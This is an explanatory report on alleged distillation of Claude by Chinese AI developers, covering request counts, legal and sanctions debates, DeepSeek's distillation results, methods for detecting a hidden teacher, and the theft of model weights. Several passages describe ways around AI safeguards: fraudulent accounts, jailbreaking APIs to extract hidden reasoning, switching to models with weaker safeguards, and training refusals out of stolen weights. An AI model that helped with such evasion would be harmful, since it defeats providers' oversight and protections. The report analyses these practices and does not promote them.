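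Tool-use sequences record a whole job. In a software repair, the model might read a file, change a line, run a test, see the test fail and try something else. Developers train the student to imitate the model's steps but usually not the computer's replies, which stay in the record so that the student can see what each step was responding to. If each step was a separate exchange and the average job took 60 steps, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would amount to about 217,000 jobs.

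Grades serve reinforcement learning. Suppose the student writes four answers to a question, and Claude, following a marking scheme, gives them 9, 6, 5 and 4 out of 10. In one common method, the training software subtracts the average mark from each:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is the mark for answer i and r̄ the average, here 6. The results are +3, 0, −1 and −2. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely. The student never sees an answer that Claude wrote, only Claude's opinion of its own answers. This is most useful for work that a program can't check, such as an essay or a legal summary.

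A reinforcement learning task consists of a problem and a way to check the solution. Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, and Xiaomi had it reconstruct the software setups programmers had been working in. A student model can attempt the same task many times. If it makes 16 attempts at each of 20,000 tasks, it has 320,000 attempts to learn from, although the developer needs its own chips to run them.

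According to Anthropic, Zhipu combined several of these before it released GLM-5.3. Its researchers turned public records of software flaws into hacking challenges, collected solutions from another American company's leading model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. In a later test by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building browser exploits.

Some of the prompts came from the developers' own customers. Xiaomi saved conversations between users and its MiMo models and replayed them to Claude. Over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Real requests are valuable because they contain the muddled instructions and half-finished code that invented prompts lack. Xiaomi's also included the names and contact details of hundreds of people, and DeepSeek's included working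 passwords for a Russian government database.

### What the evidence supports

Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on chip exports. In its February post, the company argues that Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, so this progress does not show that the chip controls have failed. That argument could be wrong even if its request counts are accurate, because Anthropic can count requests directly but has to infer how much they improved a model it did not train.

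Anthropic has not published the account records or a representative sample of the exchanges, so outsiders can't check its counts or tell how many exchanges it might have misattributed or missed. The MiniMax case looks the most solid because the requests matched a product that had not yet been released. The Moonshot evidence proves less on its own. A match with a senior employee's profile connects that person to the traffic, but Anthropic must also show that the person was working for the company's training programme.

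The American government has backed the companies. In the 8 September advisory that named transfer stations as a channel, the NSA, FBI and CISA also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) of distillation. The agencies described billions of tokens obtained through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Unlike Anthropic's list, theirs includes StepFun and leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime, which suggests that they had other sources, though these may have been other American AI companies.

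The advisory also claims that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reports. Request counts cannot establish this because they don't show how the models were made. Chinese policy documents offer a little support for the claim. Reuters found that eight government agencies had encouraged distillation in a January 2026 package on AI in manufacturing, but the documents promote it as a way to make small, cheap models for factories and do not call for distilling American ones.

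The Chinese papers are the best evidence from outside the American companies and government. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for small Qwen models. In February 2026 a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for coordinating AI agents, then training a smaller model on those plans. Both teams published this work under their own names. It makes the general accusation more believable, but the research was modest in scale and provides no evidence about fraudulent accounts.

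### Why exchange counts are a poor measure of gain

A company could also generate a lot of traffic just by comparing its model with Claude. Six runs of a coding test with 500 tasks, at 50 exchanges per task, would produce 150,000 exchanges, which equals DeepSeek's total in February. The number of DeepSeek's requests therefore does not by itself suggest training, though their content does.

The counts also combine very different exchanges. One may contain a long solution to a problem the student cannot solve, and another only a grade. Anthropic says most of the roughly 3 million exchanges it attributed to Zhipu over ten days were used to clean up answers already collected. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's totals include requests forwarded for customers, and it is unclear how many of those the companies kept. A student might learn more from 5,000 carefully selected answers than from a million near-duplicates.

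Sokhansanj argued from the February figures that distillation might not be contributing much, because DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges than MiniMax yet made some of China's strongest models. Anthropic later counted 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July, which weakens his premise that DeepSeek distilled little. It doesn't refute his conclusion, because DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April, before those exchanges. Anyone who credits distillation for that model has to point to exchanges that Anthropic missed, or to answers from other American models. Even Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the gain from a given campaign is hard to measure from outside.

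### Replies from the accused

Few of the accused companies have answered in public. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA. That denial could be true even if Moonshot collected millions of exchanges. Alibaba's statement that an American accusation had "no basis in fact or law" referred to its designation as a Chinese military company, not to distillation, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

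The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. Chinese officials were milder in talks with the American Commerce Department in Chengdu in July. According to an American official who spoke to Reuters, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

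Officials and developers have some grounds for describing distillation as normal. Elon Musk, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman, acknowledged that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Anthropic also calls the technique legitimate and says that developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

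Critics add that Anthropic is in a weak position to complain. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training. Just Security replies that authors can sue Anthropic in an American court, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have little prospect of making a Chinese laboratory pay. It adds that the American government has its own interest in what reaches the Chinese military. This reply supports the government's case well, but it supports Anthropic's less, because Anthropic is partly complaining that a competitor used its product to build another.

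### Drawing a line between ordinary and illicit distillation

Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, wrote in a memo of 23 April 2026 that the campaigns used tens of thousands of accounts and "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models", as ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports. He also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models. The administration promised to share information with American AI companies. According to TechRadar, the State Department then told its diplomats to raise the subject with other governments, in a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

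On this view, whether distillation is illicit depends mainly on how the developer gets the answers. Fraudulent accounts and large-scale covert collection count against it, but training a model on another model's text does not by itself. The distinction protects American open-model developers, but it is hard to apply to a Singapore subsidiary that passes answers to its parent. The subsidiary would break its contract without using false accounts, and the parent might learn just as much.

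The distillation campaigns don't clearly fit any category of American law. Sokhansanj argues that copyright does not protect a model's outputs, that distillation doesn't copy a patented method, and that ordinary answers are not trade secrets when anyone with an account can get them. He thinks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, is a better basis for a case. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate the act. But a banned user who returns under a false identity has arguably bypassed a barrier, and an appeals court has upheld convictions of people who entered a public website with other people's credentials.

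He conceded in July that the trade-secret argument would be stronger if distillers were obtaining full reasoning that the provider keeps private, but he saw no evidence of that. Anthropic has since claimed that Moonshot and DeepSeek did this. VOA reports that OpenAI also says it disrupted an effort to extract protected reasoning from its models, and links part of it to people associated with Moonshot. If these accounts hold up, the companies' legal position may be better than it looked in the summer, though they would still have to enforce a judgment against people in China.

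### Bills and threatened sanctions

In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorize the government to impose sanctions over distillation. The administration already had other powers, and in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that for covert, industrial-scale campaigns, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

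Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the US government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation. On 17 November, with Trump and Xi about to meet in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department was still referring reporters to earlier statements such as Bessent's. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, reports that the White House had earlier held back from listing DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

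Just Security proposes escalating in three steps. Commerce would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. The president would then create a sanctions programme aimed at the engineers, executives and resellers involved. Only if the companies continued would he bar them from dealing with Americans. Each step would come with conditions for reversing it. China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which the United States can't yet replace.

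Zhipu's record gives some reason to doubt the first step. It was already on the Entity List, for helping the Chinese military modernise, when Anthropic counted over 3.4 million exchanges from it in the summer of 2026. A company already ignoring the provider's ban has little reason to stop because of a second one. Listing could still punish the company by making chips and other American goods harder to buy, even if it doesn't close any accounts.

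### What the companies' defences have achieved

The providers have relied mostly on their own measures. Anthropic runs classifiers on requests to look for signs of distillation, and tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation so that it can ban them together. It shares technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It has also made Claude's answers less useful for training other models. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and since Fable 5.1 new API accounts cannot alter the earlier part of a conversation on which that reasoning depends. These changes slightly inconvenience honest developers, who also lose some freedom to edit conversations and see less of how the model reached its answer.

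Researchers on Zhipu's hacking project first tried to collect answers from Fable, but gave up on it when they found that its safeguards were spoiling the results. They then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and the other American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. One provider's safeguards may therefore do little more than send a developer to another provider, unless the others have comparable ones.

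By late November the safeguards seemed to be slowing Chinese developers. Besides the anonymous claim that they had delayed GLM-5.5, there is a Business Times report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts had slowed Chinese AI development more generally. Z.AI still released GLM-5.4 that month. It built the model on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size.

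## How much capability survives distillation

Anthropic can count the answers that Chinese developers collected from Claude, but outsiders can't tell how good those developers' models would be without those answers. The clearest public evidence on what distillation achieves comes from DeepSeek. In January 2025 it used its own R1 model to train six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, then published the method, the scores and the smaller models' weights.

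### DeepSeek's experiment with its own model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 attempt mathematics, coding, science and logic problems several times each. The company kept the correct attempts, except those that were hard to read or switched between languages. This produced about 600,000 solutions, including the model's reasoning. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, some of them from the training data of its earlier V3 model. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion.

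DeepSeek then fine-tuned each student on the set for two or three passes. It reports ordinary fine-tuning on written examples, which is also the method available to buyers of hosted access, although Epoch AI describes the students as learning from R1's full probabilities. DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning on the students afterwards, but thought it could have raised their scores substantially.

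| Model (percentage scores) | Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | Easier mathematics (MATH-500) | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
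| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

Small students lost far more on some tests than on others. The smallest kept 86% of R1's score on the easier mathematics test but only 26% in programming, and it did little better than guessing on the four-choice science questions. Size may not be the only cause of these uneven losses, because the two smallest students started from Qwen models specialised in mathematics.

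These scores also include whatever the students could have done without R1. To measure this, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. If we treat that model as the best alternative to distillation, the persistence fraction is the distilled student's lead over it divided by R1's lead over it.

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled student | R1 | Share of R1's lead kept |
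|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 78% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 47% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 43% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 | 66% |

In contest mathematics and programming, the student kept most of R1's advantage over the model DeepSeek trained without a teacher, but in science it kept less than half. Better reinforcement learning would have raised the teacherless model's scores and lowered these shares. But Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored about the same as the teacherless model, so DeepSeek doesn't seem to have rigged the comparison.

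DeepSeek puts the cost of writing the examples at $10,000, for the equivalent of 5,000 hours on one Nvidia H800 chip. The training that turned the V3 base model into R1 and its forerunner, R1-Zero, took about 142,000 of these chip-hours, not counting V3's own pre-training. DeepSeek does not list the cost of fine-tuning the students.

The students also need much less memory than R1. At one byte per parameter, R1 would need five H200 chips, while the 32-billion-parameter student would fit on one. The student does nearly as much calculation per token as R1, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. A police bureau with a single server might still care more about the memory savings than about losing about ten points in science.

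Outsiders don't know any of this for the campaigns against Claude, because they don't have the training examples and no accused developer has published a version of its model trained without them. DeepSeek's experiment may overstate how well distillation works, because the company had R1's full reasoning, which Anthropic normally withholds from Claude's users, and could generate unlimited attempts without losing an account. On the other hand, a Chinese developer's flagship starts from a much stronger base than a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and goes through reinforcement learning afterwards.

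### Why imitation looked like a false promise in 2023

Two years earlier, researchers at Berkeley had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. At first, crowd workers in blind comparisons rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

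On tests with right and wrong answers, however, training on broad conversations did not improve the student models' factual knowledge, coding or problem solving, and some scores fell. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style. One answered a technical question in the same tidy format as ChatGPT, but the answer was completely wrong.

Narrow imitation worked much better. A student model trained on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions about Wikipedia facts came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that kind of question. The researchers concluded that copying one behaviour was feasible, but that copying everything would take an enormous and varied collection of answers or a better base model.

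Developers in 2025 had more data and better base models. DeepSeek's set was about 29 times larger than the largest in the Berkeley study. Its examples also showed each reasoning step, and DeepSeek had checked that the solutions were correct, whereas the Berkeley team used whatever conversations people had posted online. A model can apply a method for solving equations to new problems, but it can't use a fact about one river to answer questions about another. That probably explains why DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student kept less of R1's lead in science than in contest mathematics.

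Developers can also choose examples more carefully than the Berkeley team did. *TextSeal* (2026) removed every problem that its student, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, could already solve. Students trained on a teacher's solutions to the rest improved by 10–15% on a test of school mathematics. Training methods have changed too. *SODA* describes a 2025 method called generative adversarial distillation, which lets a student learn from its own attempts even when the teacher supplies only text. A second model learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and the student learns to produce answers that the second model mistakes for the teacher's.

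### From exchanges to tokens

In February 2026 Nathan Lambert estimated in Interconnects that MiniMax and Moonshot could have collected 150–400 billion tokens of text from Claude. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each of the 16.4 million exchanges that Anthropic had attributed to the two companies. He compared this with the 20-billion-token fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, and thought it would be very reasonable to make such a set ten times larger.

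The total depends almost entirely on the assumed length of an exchange:

| Tokens per exchange | Total for 16.4 million exchanges | Multiple of Olmo 3's set |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 (Lambert's high assumption) | 410 billion | 20.5 |
| 10,000 (his low assumption) | 164 billion | 8.2 |
| 5,355 (the average in DeepSeek's set) | 88 billion | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 16 billion | 0.8 |
| 500 | 8 billion | 0.4 |

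The bottom row is more plausible than it looks. In a long coding job, the customer's software usually resends the whole conversation with every request. If a job takes 60 exchanges and each adds 500 tokens, the last exchange contains 30,000 tokens and the average one about 15,000, which is well within Lambert's range. But the job contains only 30,000 tokens of new text, or 500 per exchange. Counting the repeated text would make the collection look about 30 times larger than it is.

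Even 8 billion tokens is nearly twice what DeepSeek used to train its students, so MiniMax and Moonshot probably had enough text. They may have had more trouble using it well. Lambert notes that a teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse for no obvious reason, and that working out how to use them is a research problem. Developers also spend many tokens having a strong model clean up existing data, which leaves only a few good examples to train on.

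How much a student gains also depends on how capable it already is. If each exchange averaged 25,000 tokens, the 150,000 that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek would total 3.75 billion tokens, almost as much as the set used to train the Qwen students. But Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek V4. That is plausible, because the Qwen students were far behind R1, while DeepSeek already had strong reasoning models and used some of the exchanges only for grading.

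Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve MiniMax's and Moonshot's post-training, but he would not call distillation crucial to it. In May, he wrote in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that some Chinese laboratories were hacking or jailbreaking APIs to get more out of them, and that stopping this was important to keeping America's lead. The two judgments are consistent if a model's hidden reasoning is much more useful than its ordinary answers for training a student model.

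### A several-fold saving in computing

Epoch AI estimated in an April 2026 essay that learning from a stronger model cuts the computing a developer needs several-fold, though it called its evidence patchy.

DeepSeek's experiment is part of that evidence. The Qwen students needed several times less pre-training than models trained without R1 to reach a given score on graduate science questions, and at least hundreds of times less to reach a given score in mathematics. This reduction varies too much between tests to be a good guide to a model's general ability, so Epoch AI looked for broader comparisons.

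Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats that sixfold saving as the upper limit of what distillation contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI warns that the mini models do quite a bit worse on some other tests. These comparisons measure different things (pre-training, tokens and parameters), so they can't be averaged into one figure.

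A several-fold reduction in the computing a Chinese company needs is large, but smaller than the gap in computing between American and Chinese companies. Suppose an American company has 100 units of computing and a Chinese rival has 10. If distillation lets the rival do four times as much with each unit, it can do the work of 40 units, and the American company still has two and a half times as much. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation would not close a tenfold gap, at least for a model with broad abilities. The reduction could be much larger for a narrow skill.

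American developers also distil, which limits how far Chinese developers can catch up. They train smaller models on their own larger ones, and Lambert says they keep some models private just to generate training data. If distillation makes everyone's computing four times as effective, a tenfold gap in computing remains tenfold. Distillation narrows the gap only to the extent that Chinese developers gain more from it than American developers do, which is likely when they learn from a model they could not have afforded to build.

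The estimate also depends on how closely the student has to match its teacher. Epoch AI was interested in students that keep about 95% of the teacher's performance across many areas. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student kept 97% of R1's score on the easier mathematics test, but 91% in contest mathematics and 87% in both science and programming. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

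### What the student has to learn for itself

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, says that laboratories use a teacher model's answers mostly to prepare their own model for reinforcement learning. The big gains come during that later stage, when the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. A laboratory needs its own chips for this, as Lambert pointed out.

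DeepSeek reports that its V3 base model solved 15.6% of the AIME problems before any training in reasoning. Fine-tuning on a few thousand worked examples raised the score to 59.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 74.0%. DeepSeek prepared those examples itself, but a teacher model's answers could serve the same purpose.

A large model can also score well without the examples. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the same base by reinforcement learning alone, and it reached 77.9%, almost as high as the finished R1. This took about 5.3 million attempts, based on DeepSeek's figures for the run. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only 47.0% when trained the same way. A small developer, or one that wants a small model, therefore has more to gain from a teacher than a developer with a base model as large as V3 and the chips to train it. The Qwen results are a poor guide to how much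 Claude helped a flagship model.

The base models might already have picked up reasoning from answers that users of American models posted online. To test this, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a small Qwen mathematics model released before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. A model can therefore learn some reasoning through reinforcement learning without having seen any of o1's answers.

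High scores on a few tests can also make a student look better than it is. DeepSeek's smallest student scored 28.9% on contest mathematics, ahead of GPT-4o at 9.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 16.0%. On graduate science it scored 33.8%, far behind their 49.9% and 65.0%. Similarly, the White House memo of April 2026 argued that models from unauthorised distillation campaigns seem comparable to the original on selected tests but do not match its full performance.

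A finished model can still outperform the one it was distilled from. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested models on ten hacking scenarios based on unpublished flaws his team had found. GLM-5.1 outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, the model from which Z.ai had allegedly distilled it, though the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still did better. If the allegation is true, other training presumably helped GLM-5.1 overtake Opus 4.6. Similarly, Lambert thinks Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus.

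### Tests for a hidden teacher

Researchers have tried several ways to identify a student model's teacher from the student's behaviour, which would free investigators from relying on the providers' records. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for models that gave contradictory accounts of their identity, and measured how closely models' answers resembled one another. Most well-known models showed a high degree of distillation by these measures. The exceptions were Claude, Google's Gemini and Doubao, a Chinese model from ByteDance.

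Base models showed more signs of distillation than finished ones, which is odd if developers mainly copy other models in post-training. AI-generated text on the web could explain this. DeepSeek says some web pages in V3's pre-training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. A model could therefore call itself ChatGPT even if its developer had never sent OpenAI a request.

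Word choice is another clue. An Epoch AI essay mentions comparisons of the words and phrases that different models overuse, which seem to show that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's models to Gemini for training data. The writer was unsure how much weight to give these comparisons, and had also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

Identifying a model's teacher is easier with an earlier version of the student model. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) measures how much more strongly the later version favours each possible teacher's answers than the earlier one does, and finds distillation quite difficult to detect without such a comparison. Even with it, a Chinese model might seem to have learned from Claude when it learned from another Chinese model that had learned from Claude.

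Other methods need less information. The method in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) requires the student's weights but not the teacher's, so it can be used on most DeepSeek models but not on Alibaba's best ones, which are closed. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) proposes a test that uses only text from the student and the possible teachers. It also points out that an earlier method had no built-in way to reject every candidate, so it would name a teacher even for a model distilled from none of them.

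Open-weight models make all these tests harder to interpret, because a developer can now distill a strong model that it downloaded legally. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* argues that this uncertainty about which model was the teacher weakens claims that open models are merely disguised copies of Claude or GPT.

A provider can get stronger evidence by watermarking its model's text in advance. Its software makes certain tokens slightly more likely in certain contexts, according to a secret rule, and a student trained on enough of this text picks up the same bias. *TextSeal* tested three watermarks and found that all of them passed to the student, with no significant effect on what it learned. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) trained a Llama model on 40,000 watermarked passages and found the mark in its writing. But the test also flagged students trained on unmarked text slightly more often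 than the intended 1%, so a provider would need to test similar control students before accusing anyone. A watermark also can't identify answers that developers collected before the provider introduced it.

Identifying the teacher would not show how much the student gained. A student could pick up a watermark from a million answers that taught it nothing new. The Berkeley student models would have scored well on any test of resemblance to ChatGPT's style, although their abilities had hardly improved. Conversely, a model may improve a great deal from Claude's grades without picking up any of Claude's wording. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) comes a little closer to measuring that gain. It tried to trace individual outputs of three open models, two of them distilled by DeepSeek, back to the models they came from. That could help show what a student learned from its teacher and what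 it already knew.

### The delay to GLM-5.5

Seeing what happens when distillation gets harder is another way to gauge its value. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but had not done so by 26 November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, according to The Business Times. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

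If the source is right, the safeguards had a modest effect. Z.ai had still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, at most about two months late, and the source blamed the safeguards for only part of that delay. A longer delay, into the first quarter of 2027 or beyond, would come instead from the American rule on rented computing power that took effect on 19 November.

Other things could also have delayed GLM-5.5. It has about four times as many parameters as the model underlying GLM-5.4, and very large training runs often go wrong. Developers also miss deadlines for ordinary reasons. The rule took effect only a week before people were describing the delay, so it can't explain most of it, but Z.ai may already have been losing access to foreign data centres, or preparing to. It is also easier for a company to blame American safeguards than to admit that a training run failed, though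 nothing suggests that the source did this.

Moonshot doesn't allow a fair comparison, which would need a similar company that had lost its access to chips but not to Claude, or the reverse. People familiar with Moonshot's plans expect the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. This forecast suggests that losing access to chips would hurt a Chinese developer more than the safeguards appear to have hurt Z.ai.

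GLM-5.4 came out on 23 November, so the safeguards did not stop Z.ai from improving its models. Z.ai credits a new design for the improvement but has not said whether it also used answers from American models, perhaps ones it had collected before the safeguards improved. If it did use older answers, the full effect of the safeguards would appear only after it had used them up.

Z.ai might also find a substitute. The technology blog Interconnected, which is separate from Lambert's, describes distillation as a shortcut for companies that lack good data. Its author had recently visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories and found no Chinese equivalent of the American firms that pay engineers and consultants to write and grade training examples. One laboratory had tried some Chinese vendors and considered the quality poor. But he thinks such an industry would grow if developers needed it,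 so losing access to American models would be a temporary setback. The developer at Zyphra agrees that China has plenty of experts who could do this work, but thinks laboratories prefer distillation because managing people is slow and expensive.

Interconnected expected independent companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai to suffer most, because Alibaba and Xiaomi can draw on data from their other businesses. Anthropic has since accused both Alibaba and Xiaomi of distilling Claude, and by its count Alibaba collected far more than anyone else. Alibaba evidently still wants Claude's answers despite having its own data. That data may still make it less dependent on them, in which case its delays would be shorter than Z.ai's over the next year.

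### A baseline that may already include American answers

The lag between Chinese and American models helps determine how much a Chinese buyer gains from hosted access. But if Chinese developers shortened the lag by distilling American models, it is partly a result of hosted access:

observed lag = lag without distillation − months saved by distillation

Suppose Chinese models trail by six months and would trail by nine if nobody had distilled Claude or GPT. An engineering bureau that loses its account today waits six months for a free model as good as the one it lost. If the American companies also stopped all distillation, the wait would gradually lengthen to nine months for the bureau and everyone else who relies on Chinese models. Hosted access would already have shortened the lag by three months, so judging its importance by the six-month lag alone would understate it.

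The same problem affects the measurement of uplift. In the earlier example, a shipbuilder's staff fix 40 faults a week with an open-weight model, 100 with a hosted one and 42 after losing access to it, so the uplift is 60 and the persistence is about 3%. But suppose the open-weight model owes some of its skill to distillation, and the staff would have fixed only 34 faults a week with an undistilled version. Hosted access then accounts for an uplift of 66, and the staff keep eight of that after losing access, so the persistence is about 12%. Six of those eight come from distillation, through a Chinese AI developer's account rather than the shipbuilder's.

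The right baseline depends on the decision. An American company deciding whether to close one shipbuilder's account should use the model the shipbuilder can download today as the baseline, because closing the account will not undo earlier distillation. An official judging how much capability all hosted access has given China needs a baseline without distillation, which nobody has measured.

Chinese models' fairly steady lag in recent years doesn't settle the matter either, because it has several possible explanations. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, from the newsletter aiproem, argues that the lag may reflect a predictable delay in access and cycle time rather than weaker research, as developers wait for exclusivity to end, buy what they need and run post-training. Epoch AI thinks the lag has stayed steady because the gap in computing has too. A steady lag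 would also be consistent with Chinese developers distilling each new American model soon after its release.

If distillation is keeping the lag short, the lag should grow when access to American models closes, even if the supply of chips stays the same. But in November 2026 the United States tightened the limits on rented chips just as the safeguards were improving, so if the lag grows in 2027, either change could explain it. Interconnects had already doubted in February that the effect of distillation would be easy to see in the lag.

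A controlled experiment would be more convincing. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, and it could support that denial by training the same base model with and without Claude's answers and publishing both scores. If Anthropic still has the exchanges it says developers took, it could run a similar test by fine-tuning one of the many free-to-download Chinese base models on them and measuring how much the model improves.

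## Theft of model weights

Someone who stole Claude's weights would have all of its skills at once, including ones that no customer had thought to try, whereas a developer that distils Claude has to rebuild some of its skills from samples of its answers. As of early December 2026, no company or government had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen a frontier model's weights. The evidence therefore mostly concerns what a thief would gain and how well the companies could prevent a theft.

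### What a thief gains

Stolen weights would add the most for secret work. The shipbuilder in the earlier example couldn't send its secret naval software to an American server, which cut its uplift from 60 faults a week to 40. If it ran stolen weights on its own closed network, its staff could use the frontier model for everything, and the uplift would return to 60. A design bureau that does only secret work gains nothing from hosted access, but it could gain as much from stolen weights as an ordinary customer gains from an account.

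The American company would have no record of the thief's requests and no account to close. Its filters would stay on its own servers, and the thief could train out the model's refusals. Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, calls safeguards on downloadable models "effectively meaningless" for this reason, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that stolen weights could lack all the mitigations that apply to open models, which may make them worse than published weights in this respect. For instance, a developer that plans to publish a model can keep dangerous biology out of its training data, while one that expects to keep the weights private may rely on filters.

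The thief could also train the model further, perhaps on radar recordings that no American company has seen. It would have the full probabilities for every token, which APIs withhold, and any reasoning that the provider hides from customers. It could use those probabilities as soft targets to distil the model, as Hinton and his co-authors did, for as long as it liked and without fraudulent accounts. A Chinese company that could not openly sell a stolen Claude could train its own model on the stolen one and publish the result. Investigators would struggle to tell this from distillation through an API.

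Someone inside a laboratory's network might also find things no customer can buy, such as unreleased models and unpublished research. In December 2026, American officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that could break certain encryption standards (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). The National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, though it and other officials said the risk was not immediate or widespread.

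### What a thief still lacks

A thief who stole a model's weights could study its design but would still have to work out, or steal, the methods used to develop it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by the American research institute RAND, treats training techniques and design know-how as a separate secret from the weights. It points out that developers cannot isolate this knowledge in one file, because it is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories. An employee could give some of it away in a short conversation.

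A single theft also wouldn't supply the next model. As American companies released better models, the thief would fall behind, much as a buyer would after losing its account. It could try to train a successor from the stolen weights, but a large training run needs many chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls* reports that he expected the shortage to last at least three years. Stolen weights could let DeepSeek skip one such training run, but it would still need the chips for the next.

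### One terabyte of weights and one terabyte of answers

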